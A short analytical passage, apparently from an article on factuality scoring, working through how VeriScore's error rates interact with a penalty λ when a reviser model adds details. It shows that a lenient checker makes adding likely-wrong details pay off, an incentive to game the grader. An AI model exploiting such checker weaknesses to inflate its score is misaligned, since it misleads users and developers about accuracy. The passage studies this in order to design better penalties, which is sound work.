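In Zheng and colleagues' tests, VeriScore passed half of the unsupported claims. At that pass rate (a = 0.5) and a penalty of λ = 3, a wrong detail lowers the score by 1 point on average instead of 3, so adding any detail with more than a 50% chance of being right raises the expected score. Restoring the 75% threshold would require a penalty of 7.

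But a higher penalty also does more harm when the checker rejects a true detail. Amatya and colleagues' results suggest that VeriScore rejected about 27% of supported claims. At λ = 3, a detail that is certainly true would then earn an average of 0.73 − 3 × 0.27, or −0.08, so the reviser would do better to leave it out. At λ = 7, it would earn −1.16. Before setting a penalty, a developer needs to know how often the checker rejects supported claims and how often it accepts unsupported ones. Asking the reviser to cite the exact passage that supports each new detail should reduce wrongful rejections, because the checker then judges one passage instead of finding the evidence itself.
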